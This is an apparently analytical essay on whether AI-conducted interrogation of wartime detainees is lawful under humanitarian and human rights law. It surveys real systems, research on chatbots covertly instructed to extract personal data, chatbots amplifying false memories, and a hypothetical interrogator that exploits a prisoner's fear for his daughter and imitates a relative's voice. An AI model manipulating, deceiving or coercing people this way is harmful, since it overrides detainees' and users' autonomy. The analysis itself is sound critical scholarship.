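# Is AI-conducted psychological interrogation lawful under international humanitarian and human rights law?

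## Automated interrogation and the law that governs detainees

An automated interrogator is software that questions a detained person and chooses its next question or tone based on the answers. A human officer may or may not be present. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made such software much easier to build, and armies hold many people who have information they want. International humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law determine whether an army may use the software on these detainees. States drafted the main treaties between 1949 and 1984, with human interrogators in mind.

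An AI-conducted interrogation is subject to bans on coercion, torture and lesser ill-treatment, to the detainee's rights to silence and privacy of thought, and to rules on who is responsible for violations. It can comply with one of these and still breach another, so no single test determines whether it is lawful.

### Interrogation and the three roles of software

In *The Law of Interrogations* (2008), a paper from Canada's Office of the Judge Advocate General, Captain Sara Siebert defines interrogation as controlled and systematic questioning by specially trained and authorised personnel to obtain information. She calls it a contest of wills, since the detainee usually means to hold something back. Siebert quotes a 2004 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which visits wartime detainees and promotes the Geneva Conventions, that neither those conventions nor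 customary law prohibits interrogation. The law does, however, restrict the methods used.

Her definition assumes that the questioner is a person, but it is less clear that the law requires one. Hackett and Comninos, both of the ICRC, wrote in November 2025 that humanitarian law requires humans to make legal determinations, because its duties fall on humans and on the states or armed groups they represent. They were writing about decisions such as whom to intern and how to run a camp. Although asking a prisoner a question is not a legal determination, deciding how much pressure that prisoner may lawfully face probably is, and an automated interrogator that adapts to its subject makes a similar decision every few seconds.

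Software can advise on, monitor or conduct an interrogation. An advising system makes suggestions that a human interrogator is free to ignore. Milne and May, in *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, describe real-time prompts that could help police interviewers ask open, non-leading questions. The law article *Truth and Technology* anticipates a model that analyzes a suspect's face, voice and posture and proposes tactics that are more effective on that person and "possibly more coercive".

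A monitoring system, a successor to the polygraph, checks the detainee for signs of stress or deceit. The science behind the newer versions is disputed. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports critics' argument that AI readings of speech, vocal stress and facial expression lack scientific backing and will compound errors. In an interrogation, a false reading of deceit gives the questioner a reason to press harder on someone who has told the truth.

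A conducting system does the questioning itself. Milne and May mention chatbots that could hold many first interviews and free up police time, though they want much more research first. A conducting system that adapts to its subject must also monitor him, so one product often does both. Transcription and translation tools fill none of these roles. The Norwegian Police's *AI4Interviews* (2025) describes a pilot in which officers in two districts use voice-to-text software in interviews but still ask the questions and judge the answers themselves.

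### Two bodies of law

Humanitarian law applies in armed conflict and binds every side, including armed groups. Its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols. A state that holds a prisoner of war or an interned civilian is the detaining power and is responsible for that person's treatment. Human rights law binds states in peace and war. Its treaties include the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, the Convention against Torture of 1984, and regional treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights. Courts and committees supervise these treaties and have built up a body of rulings. Humanitarian law, as Siebert points out, has had no comparable supervision. This is one reason lawyers use human rights cases to interpret what "inhuman" means in a prison camp.

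Humanitarian law and human rights law can both apply to a prisoner at the same time. In its *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* on Israel's policies in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice repeated its view from twenty years earlier that the protection of human rights conventions "does not cease in case of armed conflict or of occupation". Some rights may be matters for humanitarian law alone, some for human rights law alone, and some for both. The court also repeated that human rights treaties cover what a state does when it exercises its jurisdiction abroad, which matters for any camp outside the detaining power's territory. Advisory opinions are not binding, but the court had taken the same view in a binding 2005 judgment in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda.

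The court's formula leaves open which rights belong in each of the three groups. Where both bodies of law apply, lawyers often use the maxim *lex specialis*, under which the more specific rule governs, or at least guides the reading of the general one. The standard example comes from the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The court said that the human right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life still applies during hostilities, but that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing is arbitrary.

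Some governments have read the maxim to mean that humanitarian law replaces human rights law once war begins. Israel argued in the proceedings that led to the 2004 opinion that human rights treaties exist to protect citizens from their own government in peacetime. The United States argued similarly about the people it detained after the attacks of September 2001. This view has some merit. The Geneva rules on prisoners are far more detailed, governments accepted them knowing the burdens they would impose in a war, and a judge who adds peacetime rights changes what those governments agreed to. But the court's position looks stronger, because the human rights treaties appear to be written for war as well as peace. The European Convention lets states suspend certain rights "in time of war", and that clause would be unnecessary if the whole treaty lapsed when war broke out.

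Whether humanitarian law displaces human rights law matters less to a prisoner under interrogation than one might expect, because humanitarian law has its own bans on torture and coercion. Displacement would still remove protections found mainly in human rights law, such as freedom of thought. Those protections matter most when questioning leaves no visible injury, as automated interrogation usually would.

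Neither humanitarian law nor human rights law accepts necessity, the plea that a state had to act to avert something worse, as a justification for torture. The Convention against Torture expressly provides that no exceptional circumstances, including a state of war, can justify it. The Geneva Conventions were written for war, and they allow for military need only in the particular rules where it was meant to count. For example, a state may intern a civilian in occupied territory for "imperative reasons of security". The rules against torture contain no such words. In *Obligations of Israel in Relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), the International Court of Justice stated that security interests are not a "free-standing exception" to humanitarian law and that any limit on a state's duties must rest on a specific rule. The case concerned relief for Gaza, but its reasoning is not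 specific to relief.

In 1999, Israel's Supreme Court held that interrogators had no authority to use physical pressure, but it left open that an individual interrogator might plead necessity at his own criminal trial. The plea could only spare that person from punishment. It would not permit a state to adopt the method, let alone build it into software in advance.

### Four classes of detainee

Which treaty protects a detainee depends on who he is and on the kind of conflict. A soldier captured in a war between states is a prisoner of war, and the Third Geneva Convention protects him. Jelena Pejic, a former ICRC legal adviser, explains in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* that his status alone allows his captor to hold him until active hostilities end, with no finding that he is dangerous. Diakonia's *Detention and IHL* adds that the captor may not punish him merely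 for having fought, but may try him for war crimes.

The Fourth Geneva Convention covers interned civilians. A state may intern them only on security grounds, must assess each person individually, and must review the decision periodically. Internment is not a criminal penalty, and an internee might never be charged with a crime.

Neither of these detailed regimes covers people held in non-international armed conflicts, which are fought between a state and an armed group or between armed groups. Their protection comes from Article 3, which is common to all four Geneva Conventions, from Additional Protocol II where its stricter conditions are met, and from customary law. Al-Dawoody and Rodenhäuser (2026), in *The protection of detainees in non-international armed conflict under international humanitarian law*, say that the vast majority of today's armed conflicts are of this type. Whether such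 a conflict exists depends on how intense the fighting is and how well organised the parties are, not on whether a government calls its opponents terrorists. The treaty rules for these conflicts are less detailed. For instance, they mention internment without defining the grounds or the procedure for it.

Criminal suspects rely mainly on human rights law, especially the 1966 Covenant. The state must tell them why it is holding them, bring them promptly before a judge and let them challenge their detention. These classes of detainee overlap. A prisoner of war accused of a war crime is also a suspect, and an interrogation begun to gather military intelligence can then supply evidence for a trial.

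A system built for one class of detainee may therefore be wrong for another. Hackett and Comninos warn of a legal "portability trap" when states move AI tools from ordinary prisons or a human rights setting into wartime detention. Developers of police questioning software might assume that a lawyer is on call and that a judge will eventually review the transcript, but an uncharged prisoner of war will usually have neither.

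### One prisoner, four settings

A single invented case makes the legal tests easier to compare. In a war between two states, one side captures an enemy soldier who has a daughter at home. He is a prisoner of war. His captors want to know his unit's positions and plans, and they use an automated interrogator to question him. The only thing that changes between versions of the case is how the captors allow the software to behave.

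- Setting A: the system tells him that it is a machine and asks open questions, such as what he was doing in the week before his capture. It does not adjust its manner to him.
- Setting B: the system adapts its tone to build rapport. If he is curt it becomes brief and businesslike, and if he jokes it jokes back.
- Setting C: the system infers from the conversation that he is afraid for his daughter. It steers the talk toward her whenever he stops cooperating. It never makes an explicit threat.
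- Setting D: the system does all this and also recommends to the guards when to isolate him and when to let him sleep, and they follow the recommendations. During the sessions it plays a synthetic voice that imitates one of his relatives.

In setting A, the software only conducts the interrogation. In settings B and C, it also monitors the detainee, and in C it produces a vulnerability profile, an estimate of what a particular person fears, wants or cannot bear. In setting D, it also advises the guards, more about the detainee's living conditions than about the questions.

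Setting B resembles good practice among human interviewers. Investigative interviewing, which many police forces now teach in place of pressing for a confession, relies on rapport and open questions to get accurate information. Setting C uses much the same skill at reading a person for a different purpose, and it raises most of the hard legal questions. Setting D is easier to object to, partly because it departs from the ordinary regime of a prisoner-of-war camp, which Hackett and Comninos describe as non-punitive, without close confinement, and with extensive freedom of movement inside the perimeter.

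### What states are known to have done

As of early December 2026, no public report in English appears to describe a state using an automated interrogator on wartime detainees. In an October 2025 Lieber Institute series, Pejic found "hardly any public record" of military AI in wartime detention apart from biometrics. American-led forces collected fingerprints, iris scans and facial photographs from almost nine million people in Afghanistan, and the US military enrolled roughly two million more in Iraq. These systems identify detainees but do not question them. Since armies rarely publish how they interrogate, the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried automated interrogation.

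Human interrogators committed the abuse on record. Human Rights Watch's *Russia's Systematic Torture of Ukrainian POWs* (2025) includes the account of a 50-year-old sergeant whom three Russian military intelligence officials tied to a chair in September 2022. They gave him electric shocks for two to three hours, using a field telephone and other devices, and demanded Ukrainian positions and the names of his commanders. Machines play a minor part in other questioning. Shostal's *Polygraph for Military and Suspects* reports that Ukrainian authorities give polygraph tests to prisoners of war, but the account is thin and does not mention AI.

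The United States has used AI in interrogation training. *Intel experts field AI tools in new training exercise* (Yastrzab, 2026) reports that staff at a Texas base used AI to produce nearly 1,700 roles in two weeks for a February 2026 exercise that included simulated interrogations. A separate system translated foreign-language sessions for observers with a delay of about half a second. The interrogators were human, and the people they questioned were role-players.

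Israel has used language models on data closer to the kind needed for a vulnerability profile. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, an investigation published in March 2025, found that the army's Unit 8200 was training a large model on millions of intercepted Palestinian conversations, partly so that it could answer questions about specific individuals. It was unclear whether the army had deployed this model, but smaller ones were already helping commanders choose people to arrest. The investigation also cites testimony given more than a decade earlier by former soldiers of the unit, who said they had collected details of civilians' debts, illnesses and sexual orientation for possible blackmail, in effect compiling vulnerability profiles by hand. The investigation does not show that any of this software has questioned a detainee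 or briefed an interrogator, so a link to settings C and D remains an inference.

The synthetic voice in setting D is based on forecasts. Logan (2026), in *Deepfakes in Interrogations*, considers it inevitable that police will use AI-generated fakes to obtain confessions, and Kallberg and Hamilton, in *US military must prepare for POW concerns in the deepfake era*, warn that captors could show fakes to prisoners of war to manipulate them. The closest reported practice targets families rather than prisoners. In Ukrinform's *Dobroserdov*, the Ukrainian commissioner for missing persons says that Russians have put missing soldiers' faces onto photographs of prisoners and sent the pictures to the soldiers' families.

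## How automated questioners work and what tests of them have found

In all four settings of the invented case, the interrogation software repeats the same basic cycle. It takes in data, infers something about the prisoner, chooses what to ask next, measures his reaction and revises its estimate of him. *Stranger than Science Fiction* (McAllister, 2017), an early law article on robot interrogators, borrows a similar description from robotics, in which sensors detect changes in the surroundings, processors decide how to respond, and effectors carry out the decision, which a system that can only talk does through its next sentence.

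The data may be only the prisoner's words, or may also include his voice, video of his face, or files his captors already hold. The software uses the data to estimate something about him, perhaps that he misunderstood the question or that he misses his daughter. Older programs stored such estimates as named scores that a programmer could look up. A large language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so anything the prisoner lets slip can influence the next question, even if nobody asked for a vulnerability profile and no file contains one. A captor who believes he bought setting B could therefore end up running setting C.

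The software needs a measure of success to choose its questions. The obvious measures are how long the prisoner talks, how often he refuses to answer and how many place names he mentions. These are poor measures because they do not show whether he has named the right places, which the software can check only if his captors have other intelligence. Software that adjusts its questions to improve these measures will favour whatever makes the prisoner talk, whether or not what he says is true. It can adjust within one conversation, and developers can also retrain it on many transcripts, so that what got one prisoner talking shapes the questions for the next.

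The settings differ in how much of this cycle the captors enable. Only in D can the software affect anything outside the conversation, because the guards act on its advice. In *Coercion without contact*, a 2026 editorial in Torture Journal, Perez-Sales calls this kind of tool "AI-assisted protocol optimisation", meaning algorithms that recommend interrogation schedules, detention conditions and the order of questions, all chosen to increase psychological pressure. He adds that interrogators could use live readings of the body to identify when a person is most vulnerable. His survey includes both technologies already in use and ones that are only proposed.

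### Analiza

"Interrogation of an Alleged CIA Agent", a 1983 article in the CIA's in-house journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a working version of the cycle. It became public in 2014, after a former employee sued for the agency's old files, according to Szoldra's *6 Of The Most Fascinating Stories From The CIA's Huge Archive*. The article presents a conversation between "Joe Hardesty", whom a foreign government suspects of working for the CIA, and an interrogator called A.I., which is a program named Analiza running on a microcomputer.

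Analiza searched Hardesty's answers for key words and phrases and built new questions from them, according to ClearanceJobs (2014). It also had a master list of questions. Because it stored every answer, it could narrow its questioning over time and return to subjects he avoided or dwelt on. Vice's *The CIA Used Artificial Intelligence to Interrogate Its Own Agents* quotes the CIA article's description of the program as "probing Joe's vulnerabilities". The program built a crude vulnerability profile from focus variables, which recorded the subjects he concentrated on, and profile variables, which tracked his hostility, inquisitiveness, talkativeness and understandability.

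Analiza had little understanding of what it said. Sternstein's *How AI voicebots threaten the psyche of US service members and spies* (Defense News and Military Times, May 2025; reposted in full by Argentina's defence university, UNDEF, as *Cómo los robots de voz de IA amenazan la psiquis*) gives an example. When Hardesty said that his questioner would "do in my government" given the chance, Analiza swapped the pronouns and turned his words into a question: "You are prone to think I would do in your government because?" In the extract that Vice prints, it also threatened Hardesty, warning that with his attitude he might not leave the country for a long time. When he demanded an explanation, it told him to think about it. The threat was a stock line with no plan behind it, but a real prisoner would have had no way of knowing that.

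Vice presents the program as the CIA interrogating its own agent, while Szoldra describes it as a tool to help officers withstand interrogation. Szoldra's reading fits the script better, because the interrogator plays a foreign government and Hardesty keeps insisting that he works for a firm called Worldwide Leasing, which an undercover officer would need to practise. None of these accounts describes Analiza questioning a real prisoner or reports how much information it obtained from anyone. ClearanceJobs thought it foolish to assume that the CIA had dropped the idea, but offered no evidence that the agency had continued with it.

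According to ClearanceJobs, one lasting advantage of the machine is that it never needs to eat, sleep or use the toilet. A human interrogator's tiredness roughly limits how long a session can last. Software removes that limit, although the prisoner still tires.

*Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the same CIA journal in March 2026, urges the agency to consider how AI could make case officers more persuasive with agents and potential recruits. The article is about recruitment rather than detention, but questioning detainees takes much the same skill in reading a person and adjusting to him.

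### The AVATAR kiosk

Researchers at the University of Arizona developed AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time) as a kiosk for border crossings. An animated officer on a screen asks the traveller a short series of questions. Unlike Analiza, which used only typed words, AVATAR has sensors that record the traveller's voice, eyes and face during the questioning. The software looks for signs of deceit, and a human officer decides whether to question the traveller further. The developers tested it at Nogales, on Arizona's border with Mexico, in 2012 and at Bucharest's airport in 2013. Perez-Sales groups it with other systems that turn expressions, gaze, voice and speech into a credibility score.

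Aaron Elkins, one of AVATAR's developers, told CNBC in 2018 that the system was right 60 to 75% of the time and occasionally 80%. That may be tolerable at a border, because a traveller wrongly flagged as lying usually has a second interview with a person and then continues the journey. A prisoner wrongly flagged, however, goes back to the same questioner.

### The Pentagon's voice agent and polygraph programme

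Security vetting gave the US government a reason to automate interviews. *The Effectiveness of a National Security Screening Interview Conducted by a Computer-Generated Agent* (Pollina and Barretta, 2014) tested an on-screen agent that asked volunteers the kind of personal questions that applicants for security clearances must answer. The volunteers admitted more to the agent than they had on a questionnaire. However, a questionnaire is a weak baseline, and the result does not show how the agent would compare with a skilled human interviewer.

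The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people who hold or want clearances, has since developed a voice agent. Its officials wrote in 2022 that nobody yet knew whether software could conduct a whole security interview without human help, though they called the results of mock sessions "encouraging". In the article that UNDEF reposted, DCSA spokesperson Royal Reff told Sternstein that the agency developed the system to reduce the gender and cultural biases of human interviewers. He also said that similar systems were in use worldwide, including by state and local police in the United States, and that the agency needed to understand them. The article is decent evidence that the technology exists but weak evidence about who has been questioned by it, since it names no police force or army that has used such a system and mentions no wartime detainees.

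Reff said that volunteers could raise concerns after every test and that none had indicated psychological or other harm. But the experiments with a recent prototype excluded people with mental disorders. Renée Cummings, a data scientist and criminal psychologist at the University of Virginia, pointed out that real security interviews usually make no such exception. The exclusion was probably an ordinary, sensible ethical precaution, but it removed the people whom the questioning was most likely to hurt, so we can learn little about the risk to them from the lack of reported harm. Prisoner-of-war camps cannot exclude such people, and many prisoners arrive straight from combat, some wounded or in shock.

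DCSA also wants to modernise its polygraph programme. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reports that the agency requested $30.3 million over five years for "Polygraph Next", beginning with $6.42 million in 2027. Congress had not approved the money by late September 2026. The plan includes machine-learning scoring and "standoff sensing", which means taking readings from a person's body without attaching anything to it. Two companies have been building prototypes since 2023. Presage Technologies says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and Altec Research tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. The agency's 2026 budget papers also described plans, without new funding, to collect field data with an eye-movement lie detector, according to Biometric Update's *Eye movement deception detection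 studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*.

The agency then played down the role of AI. It said, in a statement Sternstein reported on 5 October 2026, that active research on modernising the polygraph involved no generative AI, large language models, or analysis of voices or facial expressions, although the Pentagon would keep monitoring such technologies. As recently as July, the Pentagon had been preparing tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to declassified slides and earlier official statements. The agency did not address other models on the slides, which researchers had been developing to detect deception in speech and writing. Its statement also does not rule out software that scores heart rate, which is neither generative nor a language model, so the budget request and the statement can both be accurate. The statement concerns the polygraph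 programme, and the voice agent is a separate project.

All of these American programmes are meant to vet staff and find insiders who leak or spy. Applicants for a security clearance have a strong reason to sit through the interview, but they can withdraw and look for another job.

### Whether people tell a machine more

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran a randomised trial with 502 people. Some talked to an ordinary chatbot and others to one with hidden instructions to extract personal details. Depending on the strategy, the extracting chatbot asked outright, offered something useful in return, or responded with sympathy and shared confidences of its own. The extracting chatbots obtained significantly more personal information than the ordinary ones. The sympathetic approach worked best, and participants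 perceived little risk in it.

This is a concern for setting B, which also relies on rapport. Software is friendly because somebody chose friendliness as a technique, and most people in the trial did not see it as one. Unlike them, the prisoner in setting B knows he is being interrogated, but he may not stay on guard through a tenth pleasant conversation.

An older experiment suggests that people may also open up because they think no person is there. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had participants talk about their health with an animated interviewer, telling some that a computer was running it and others that a human was operating it from another room. Those who believed a computer was running it reported less fear of disclosing things and showed their sadness more openly. On this evidence, telling the prisoner in setting A that he is talking to a machine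 could make him say more, even though telling him looks like a protection. If he took "only a computer" to mean that nobody would judge him, as it does in a health interview, he would be mistaken, because his captors read the transcript.

### Whether tailoring adds persuasive force

Setting C depends on the idea that knowing about a person makes them easier to influence. Most of the research on this comes from politics, and the results of two large studies appear to conflict.

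In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people in the United States debate social and political questions online against either another person or GPT-4, then a leading language model. In half of the debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, sex, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. The odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people who lacked such facts, though this estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 26% to about 161%. Without personal information, GPT-4 did about as well as a human.

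*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Personalisation changed people's attitudes by less than one percentage point on average, far less than other methods did. Additional training aimed at persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

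The second study deserves more weight on the average effect because of its size and the range of models it tested. Both may be right, since Salvi's team compared a tailored machine with ordinary people, whereas Hackenburg's compared tailored and untailored versions of a machine that was already persuasive. If tailoring adds little, the military argument for setting C would be weaker, because an army would be taking on the legal risk of a vulnerability profile for little benefit.

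But neither study tested anything close to setting C. Knowing that a man is 34 and votes conservative is very different from knowing that he lies awake worrying about his daughter. The participants also only had to shift an opinion, and they risked nothing by doing so. The prisoner's captors want him to give up information that could get his friends killed, which he could do without changing his opinion of the war.

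### Leading questions and false memories

If the prisoner does talk, he may honestly say something false. Psychologists have known for decades that a leading question can alter a witness's memory. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot makes this effect stronger in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and randomly divided them into four groups. One group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five was about a security camera at the spot where the robbers dropped off their car, although the robbers had come on foot.

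The second group answered these questions in a written survey, and the third answered them for a "police chatbot" that read out a script. The fourth group used a chatbot that ran on a language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with each answer and elaborate on it. If a participant confirmed the false detail about the car, this chatbot congratulated him and explained how useful the camera footage might be to the investigation. Everyone took a memory test immediately and again a week later.

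| Questioning before the memory test | False memories at once (out of 5) | After one week (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

Participants questioned by the generative chatbot initially formed over three times as many false memories as those who were not questioned. After a week, the ratio had dropped to less than two because the unquestioned group had started to make mistakes too. The chatbot group was still more confident in its false memories than the unquestioned group. People with less experience of chatbots were more susceptible.

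The scripted chatbot's results did not differ significantly from those of the online survey, so a chat window alone seems to have little effect. The damage came from the praise and elaboration. The study is therefore a fairly good guide to systems that reward a subject for giving the expected answer, but a poor guide to chatbots in general. An automated interrogator that adjusts itself to keep a prisoner talking could start giving such rewards without anyone instructing it to.

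In *Slip Through the Chat*, a 2025 follow-up by much of the same team, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Participants then received no intervention, read an honest or misleading summary, or discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. This time the chatbot introduced its errors in ordinary conversation. Together, the two experiments give captors a self-interested reason to prefer setting A, with its open questions, and give courts a reason to distrust statements from the other three settings.

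### Whether software can detect lies

People are bad at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying, and found that they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given them 50%. Some machines do better than this under controlled conditions.

The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, the US government's specialist unit for questioning terrorism suspects, reviewed the science of interrogation in 2016. Perez-Sales, who still treats that review as the baseline, cites it and more recent technical work for the conclusion that accuracy in the laboratory does not transfer reliably to real interrogations. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, likewise doubted remote sensing. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2021), JASON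 found radar, thermal imaging, eye tracking and laser measurement of the heartbeat mostly unproven for detecting lies, and none of them mature. It also called voice stress analysis "useless".

JASON judged the polygraph more favorably. It accepted that the test can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance" when the questions concern a specific incident, but not in screening or at a distance. DCSA wants to use Polygraph Next for screening, and partly at a distance. Interrogating a prisoner about a single known event, such as who ordered a particular attack, is closer to the use that JASON accepted, but questioning him broadly about his unit's plans is not.

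Language models can be used to detect lies from text rather than heartbeats, but their results are uneven. In *Lie Detection Algorithms Disrupt the Social Dynamics of Accusation Behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) trained one on short written statements about people's weekend plans, and it classified 67% of them correctly. Participants' responses to the algorithm were more worrying than its error rate. Most declined to consult it, but those who did usually followed its predictions of a lie, and they accused people far more often than participants normally would. A human officer working alongside an automated interrogator may therefore be a weaker check on its judgments than expected.

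Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, had AI models judge whether people in recordings were lying. With interrogation-style recordings, the AI correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, because it judged most speakers to be lying. In more casual settings, it tended to judge people truthful. Newer models may do better, but an AI that is biased towards judging people as liars in interrogations is poorly suited to use in them.

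Suppose a system judges both lies and truths correctly 75% of the time, the top of the usual range Elkins gave for AVATAR. If a prisoner gives 100 answers, 20 of them lies, the system catches 15 of the lies but also flags 20 of the 80 true answers, so 20 of its 35 accusations are false. The share of false accusations rises if he lies less. At the error rates in Markowitz and Levine's interrogation test, the system would flag about 64 of the 80 true answers. In setting C, each of those flags could count as a failure to cooperate and bring the conversation back to his daughter.

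### From volunteers to prisoners

Every participant in these experiments could end the questioning. The CIA's 1983 article, which UNDEF reposted, includes a joke that Hardesty could switch the interrogator off if the questions got too uncomfortable, which nobody can do in a real foreign interrogation. The volunteers in the study by Chan and colleagues spent 10 to 20 minutes with their chatbot. A prisoner of war may face an automated interrogator for months, and the people who operate it also control his food, mail and contact with other prisoners.

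The experiments almost certainly underestimate psychological harm, because researchers screen out fragile volunteers, keep sessions short and let anyone leave. There are also signs of harm among people who were free to log off. Sternstein's 2025 article mentions allegations that a teenager died by suicide, and that several other people suffered mental distress, after talking with companion chatbots that used antagonising language. Those chatbots were commercial products that nobody designed to break down resistance.

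For disclosure, it is harder to tell whether the experiments overstate or understate the effect on prisoners. A captured soldier has more to hide than a volunteer and has people he could betray, and his army may have trained him to resist. Results like those of Zhan's team therefore probably overstate how much he would disclose in settings A and B. In C and D, though, the software can exploit the prisoner's isolation, which no experiment reproduced. A man who has spoken to nobody else for three weeks may confide in a machine that he would have ignored on his first day. Isolation may also make him easier to persuade, and the small effect of tailoring in Hackenburg's study does not establish that the effect would be small on someone whose fears the software has had weeks to learn.

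A prisoner's memory could also be easier or harder to distort than a volunteer's. Exhaustion and repeated questioning make people more suggestible, and a prisoner has reason to please his questioner. But he knows where his unit was far better than a volunteer knows a silent video seen once, and well-learned facts are harder to overwrite. He may also say something false that he does not believe, just to end the session. The memory experiments did not measure that, because their participants had no need to escape the questioning.

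Lie detectors are probably less accurate on prisoners than on volunteers. A prisoner has a lot at stake whether or not he is lying, and fear can cause the same sweating and hesitation that the software treats as signs of guilt. Some researchers argue that high stakes make liars easier to spot, but even if that is true, it would not protect an honest prisoner who is terrified that nobody will believe him. Differences in language and culture add errors when developers have trained the software on people from their own side.

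A captor could ask a prisoner whether he minds talking to a machine, much as DCSA's volunteers agreed to take part, but his consent would not solve these problems. Perez-Sales argues that detention makes truly voluntary consent impossible, even when the stated purpose is only to assess someone. That may go slightly too far for setting A, since a prisoner can sincerely prefer a polite machine to a hostile officer. But that preference is much less than a volunteer's consent, because the volunteer could also have declined to be questioned at all.

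No ethics board could approve the experiment that would settle these questions. As Cummings told Sternstein, researchers cannot expose a person to extreme torture by an avatar to see what happens. The nearest evidence comes from past government interrogations conducted by humans.

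## The ban on coercing prisoners of war and other wartime detainees

A captor may ask a prisoner of war about anything, but the prisoner has to answer only a few questions. Both rules come from Article 17 of the Third Geneva Convention, the main provision on interrogating captured soldiers. The chapter on questioning in the ICRC's 2020 commentary on the convention, printed as *Article 17* (2021), explains that the rules apply from the moment a person falls into enemy hands until his final release. It adds that compliance has been hard to monitor because questioning often starts just after combat, or even during it, when emotions run high and supervision may be limited.

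### Article 17, clause by clause

Under Article 17 of the Third Geneva Convention, a prisoner of war who is questioned must give his surname, first names, rank, date of birth and service number, or equivalent information. If he wilfully refuses, the captor may restrict the privileges that go with his rank or status. Marten Zwanenburg points out in *Know Thy Enemy* (2021) that this is the only sanction the article allows. An officer might lose some of the comforts of his rank, but the captor may not cut any prisoner's food or mail for refusing. The article does not stop a prisoner from saying more, and any duty he has to keep military secrets comes from his own country's law.

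For all other information, the article prohibits torture and "any other form of coercion". The ban covers "information of any kind whatever", whereas its predecessor in the 1929 convention covered only information about the prisoner's armed forces or country. The wider wording matters for a system that builds vulnerability profiles because it also covers personal information, such as what a prisoner might say about his daughter.

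The next sentence bars captors from threatening or insulting prisoners who refuse to answer, or exposing them to "unpleasant or disadvantageous treatment of any kind". Zarrilli (2022), in *Paving the Way for Mind-Reading*, finds nearly the same wording in a 1918 agreement between Britain and Germany. Each country promised not to threaten or insult prisoners who kept silent, or treat them less favourably than other prisoners.

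That comparison is still a workable test. If guards do something unwelcome to a silent prisoner that they would not do to a talkative one, they have probably breached the article, however minor the treatment. Rewards are harder to judge, because a prisoner who gets extra rations for talking is better off than one who stays silent. Siebert's paper for Canada's Office of the Judge Advocate General treats extra rations as a lawful incentive and the withholding of ordinary rations as unlawful. On this view, a captor may reward talking with better treatment than the convention guarantees, but may never make the guaranteed treatment depend on talking.

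Captors must also question a prisoner in a language he understands. Machine translation could let an army with one interpreter question a hundred prisoners at once, but a system that translates a prisoner's dialect badly would not meet this rule. It might also record his confusion as evasion. If a prisoner is too ill or badly hurt to state his identity, his captors must hand him to the medical service. They may then establish who he is "by all possible means", but still without coercion.

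Article 13 adds a general duty to treat prisoners humanely and to protect them against intimidation and insults, whether or not anyone is questioning them. In its older commentary, which Siebert cites, the ICRC took the protection against intimidation to cover a prisoner's "moral independence". This broad idea applies more naturally to emotional manipulation by an interrogator than to physical violence. A prisoner accused of a crime is also protected against forced admissions of guilt.

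### Civilians and detainees in civil wars

Article 31 of the Fourth Convention gives civilians in enemy hands a similar protection. It prohibits "physical or moral coercion" against them, in particular to obtain information "from them or from third parties". A captor therefore may not put pressure on an interned woman to make her brother talk. According to the ICRC's 1958 commentary, the ban applies "whether the pressure is direct or indirect, obvious or hidden", so it could cover software that exerts hidden pressure without making an explicit threat.

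However, Zwanenburg explains that under the same commentary the ban does not apply wherever the convention itself authorises force, including "in regard to everything connected with internment". This most naturally means that guards may, for example, move an internee to his quarters against his will. If the exception also covered interrogating internees, it would leave very little of a rule that specifically mentions coercion to obtain information. The ICRC completed an updated commentary on the Fourth Convention in 2025, so arguments on either side that rely on the 1958 text now carry less authority.

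Article 31 has no counterpart to the clause on unpleasant or disadvantageous treatment, although Article 33 prohibits "all measures of intimidation". Article 5 may create another gap. It lets a state, on its own territory, deny certain rights to a civilian whom it definitely suspects of hostile activity if his exercising them would harm its security, though it must still treat him humanely. A government might argue that the protection in Article 31 is one of the rights it can deny. The argument looks weak, because freedom from coercion is not an act by the detainee that could endanger anyone, but the wording does not rule it out.

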